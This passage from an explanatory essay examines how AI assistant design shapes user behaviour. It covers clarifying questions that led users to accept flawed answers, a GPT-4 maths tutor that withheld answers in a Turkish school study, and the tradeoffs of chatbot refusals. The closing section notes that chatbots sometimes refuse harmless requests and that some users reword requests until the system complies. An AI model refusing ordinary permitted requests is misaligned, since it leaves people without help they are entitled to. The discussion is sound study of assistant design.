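| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |

The last difference may be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but did not report more trust in the assistant.

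The assistant's questions were most misleading when an error was closely related to something it had asked about. In the lock task, for example, the assistant asked whether users wanted to install the lock themselves. It could then recommend a lock that suited this preference but took two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it within one. People accepted 60% of answers with this kind of error unchanged, compared with 43% when the error concerned a subject the assistant had not asked about. They may have assumed that because the assistant remembered their preference, it had also accounted for the deadline.

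On these figures, asking questions would have to reduce the number of flawed answers by at least a quarter, or people would end up accepting more of them. That seems achievable when most errors come from missing facts, as many do in medical conversations. It is much harder when a model overlooks something the user has already stated, because another question does not fix that. All the errors in this experiment were oversights of this kind.

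Zheng and colleagues used shopping and travel decisions with no real consequences, so people might read medical advice more carefully. But higher satisfaction accompanied less checking in their experiment, so participants' preference for Wayfinding AI in the Google study is not evidence that it made them safer. A useful next test would be to plant errors in the answers of a health assistant that asks users questions, then count how many errors users catch. An assistant could also repeat the user's requirements beside its recommendation and tick the ones it had checked, though a false tick would be more persuasive than no tick.

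Assistants that ask for missing facts may also keep people from learning to offer them, which would matter when they use another product or have only ten minutes with a doctor. Or the questions may teach people what to mention, so that someone often asked by a chatbot when a pain began starts to say so unprompted. Neither experiment followed people long enough to find out. A lack of learning is not always a good reason to withhold protection, though. Google's redesigned browser warning protected millions of people who still did not understand the danger, and most of them were probably better off.

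### A maths tutor that withholds the answer

Students do schoolwork in order to learn, so a chatbot that does the work for them can defeat its purpose. Bastani and colleagues (PNAS, 2025) tested this in a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics either with their usual course materials alone or with one of two chatbots based on GPT-4. One chatbot behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other acted as a tutor, instructed to give hints without revealing the answer and supplied with the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

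During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. They then all took an exam without AI. Students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had practiced with the tutor did about as well as those who had practiced without AI.

The tutor therefore prevented most of the harm but did not produce a measurable gain on the exam, despite the large improvement in practice. A school that judged either chatbot by students' practice scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions to work from, and the experiment cannot show how much each change helped. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students who copy correct answers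 may learn no more than those who copy wrong ones.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that protection keeps people from learning, because the chatbot with fewer restrictions left students worse prepared. What the user has to do seems to matter more than how protective the design is. A student who gets a hint still has to work out a step, but a user whose request is silently corrected has nothing left to work out.

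Students can avoid the limit at home by opening another chatbot in a second window. They may do so if the tutor feels slow or unhelpful, so it has to be good enough that they want to keep using it. Teachers can help by setting some work that students do without AI, which also shows them what they have not yet learned.

### Limits and the user's purpose

A limit on what a system will answer can suit one person but fail another who types the same words. A student who pastes in an equation may need a hint, while a parent checking homework needs the solution. A question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse, someone with a bad back or someone who is thinking of suicide. Refusing to answer might protect the last person, but it could lead the others to guess or use a less careful source.

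Refusals can also lead to arguments. When people sought information in the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, refusals were linked more strongly to users disputing the reply than to users asking for evidence. Some of those users were probably right to object, because chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests. Others may have kept rewording a request until the system complied. The records do not show which was more common.

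Asking about the user's purpose would let a chatbot apply fewer blanket limits. People can lie, but naive users have no harmful intent to hide, so most of them have little reason to. Each question takes time, though, and users with no problem to solve would soon tire of explaining themselves.

Organisations that set up a chatbot for one purpose have an easier task than the maker of a general chatbot, who has to infer the purpose from a few typed words or interrupt the user to ask. A school knows that students use its maths tutor to learn, and a hospital pharmacy knows that its staff need exact doses. Each can choose limits, sources and pauses to suit that work, and test them with the people who will use the system.
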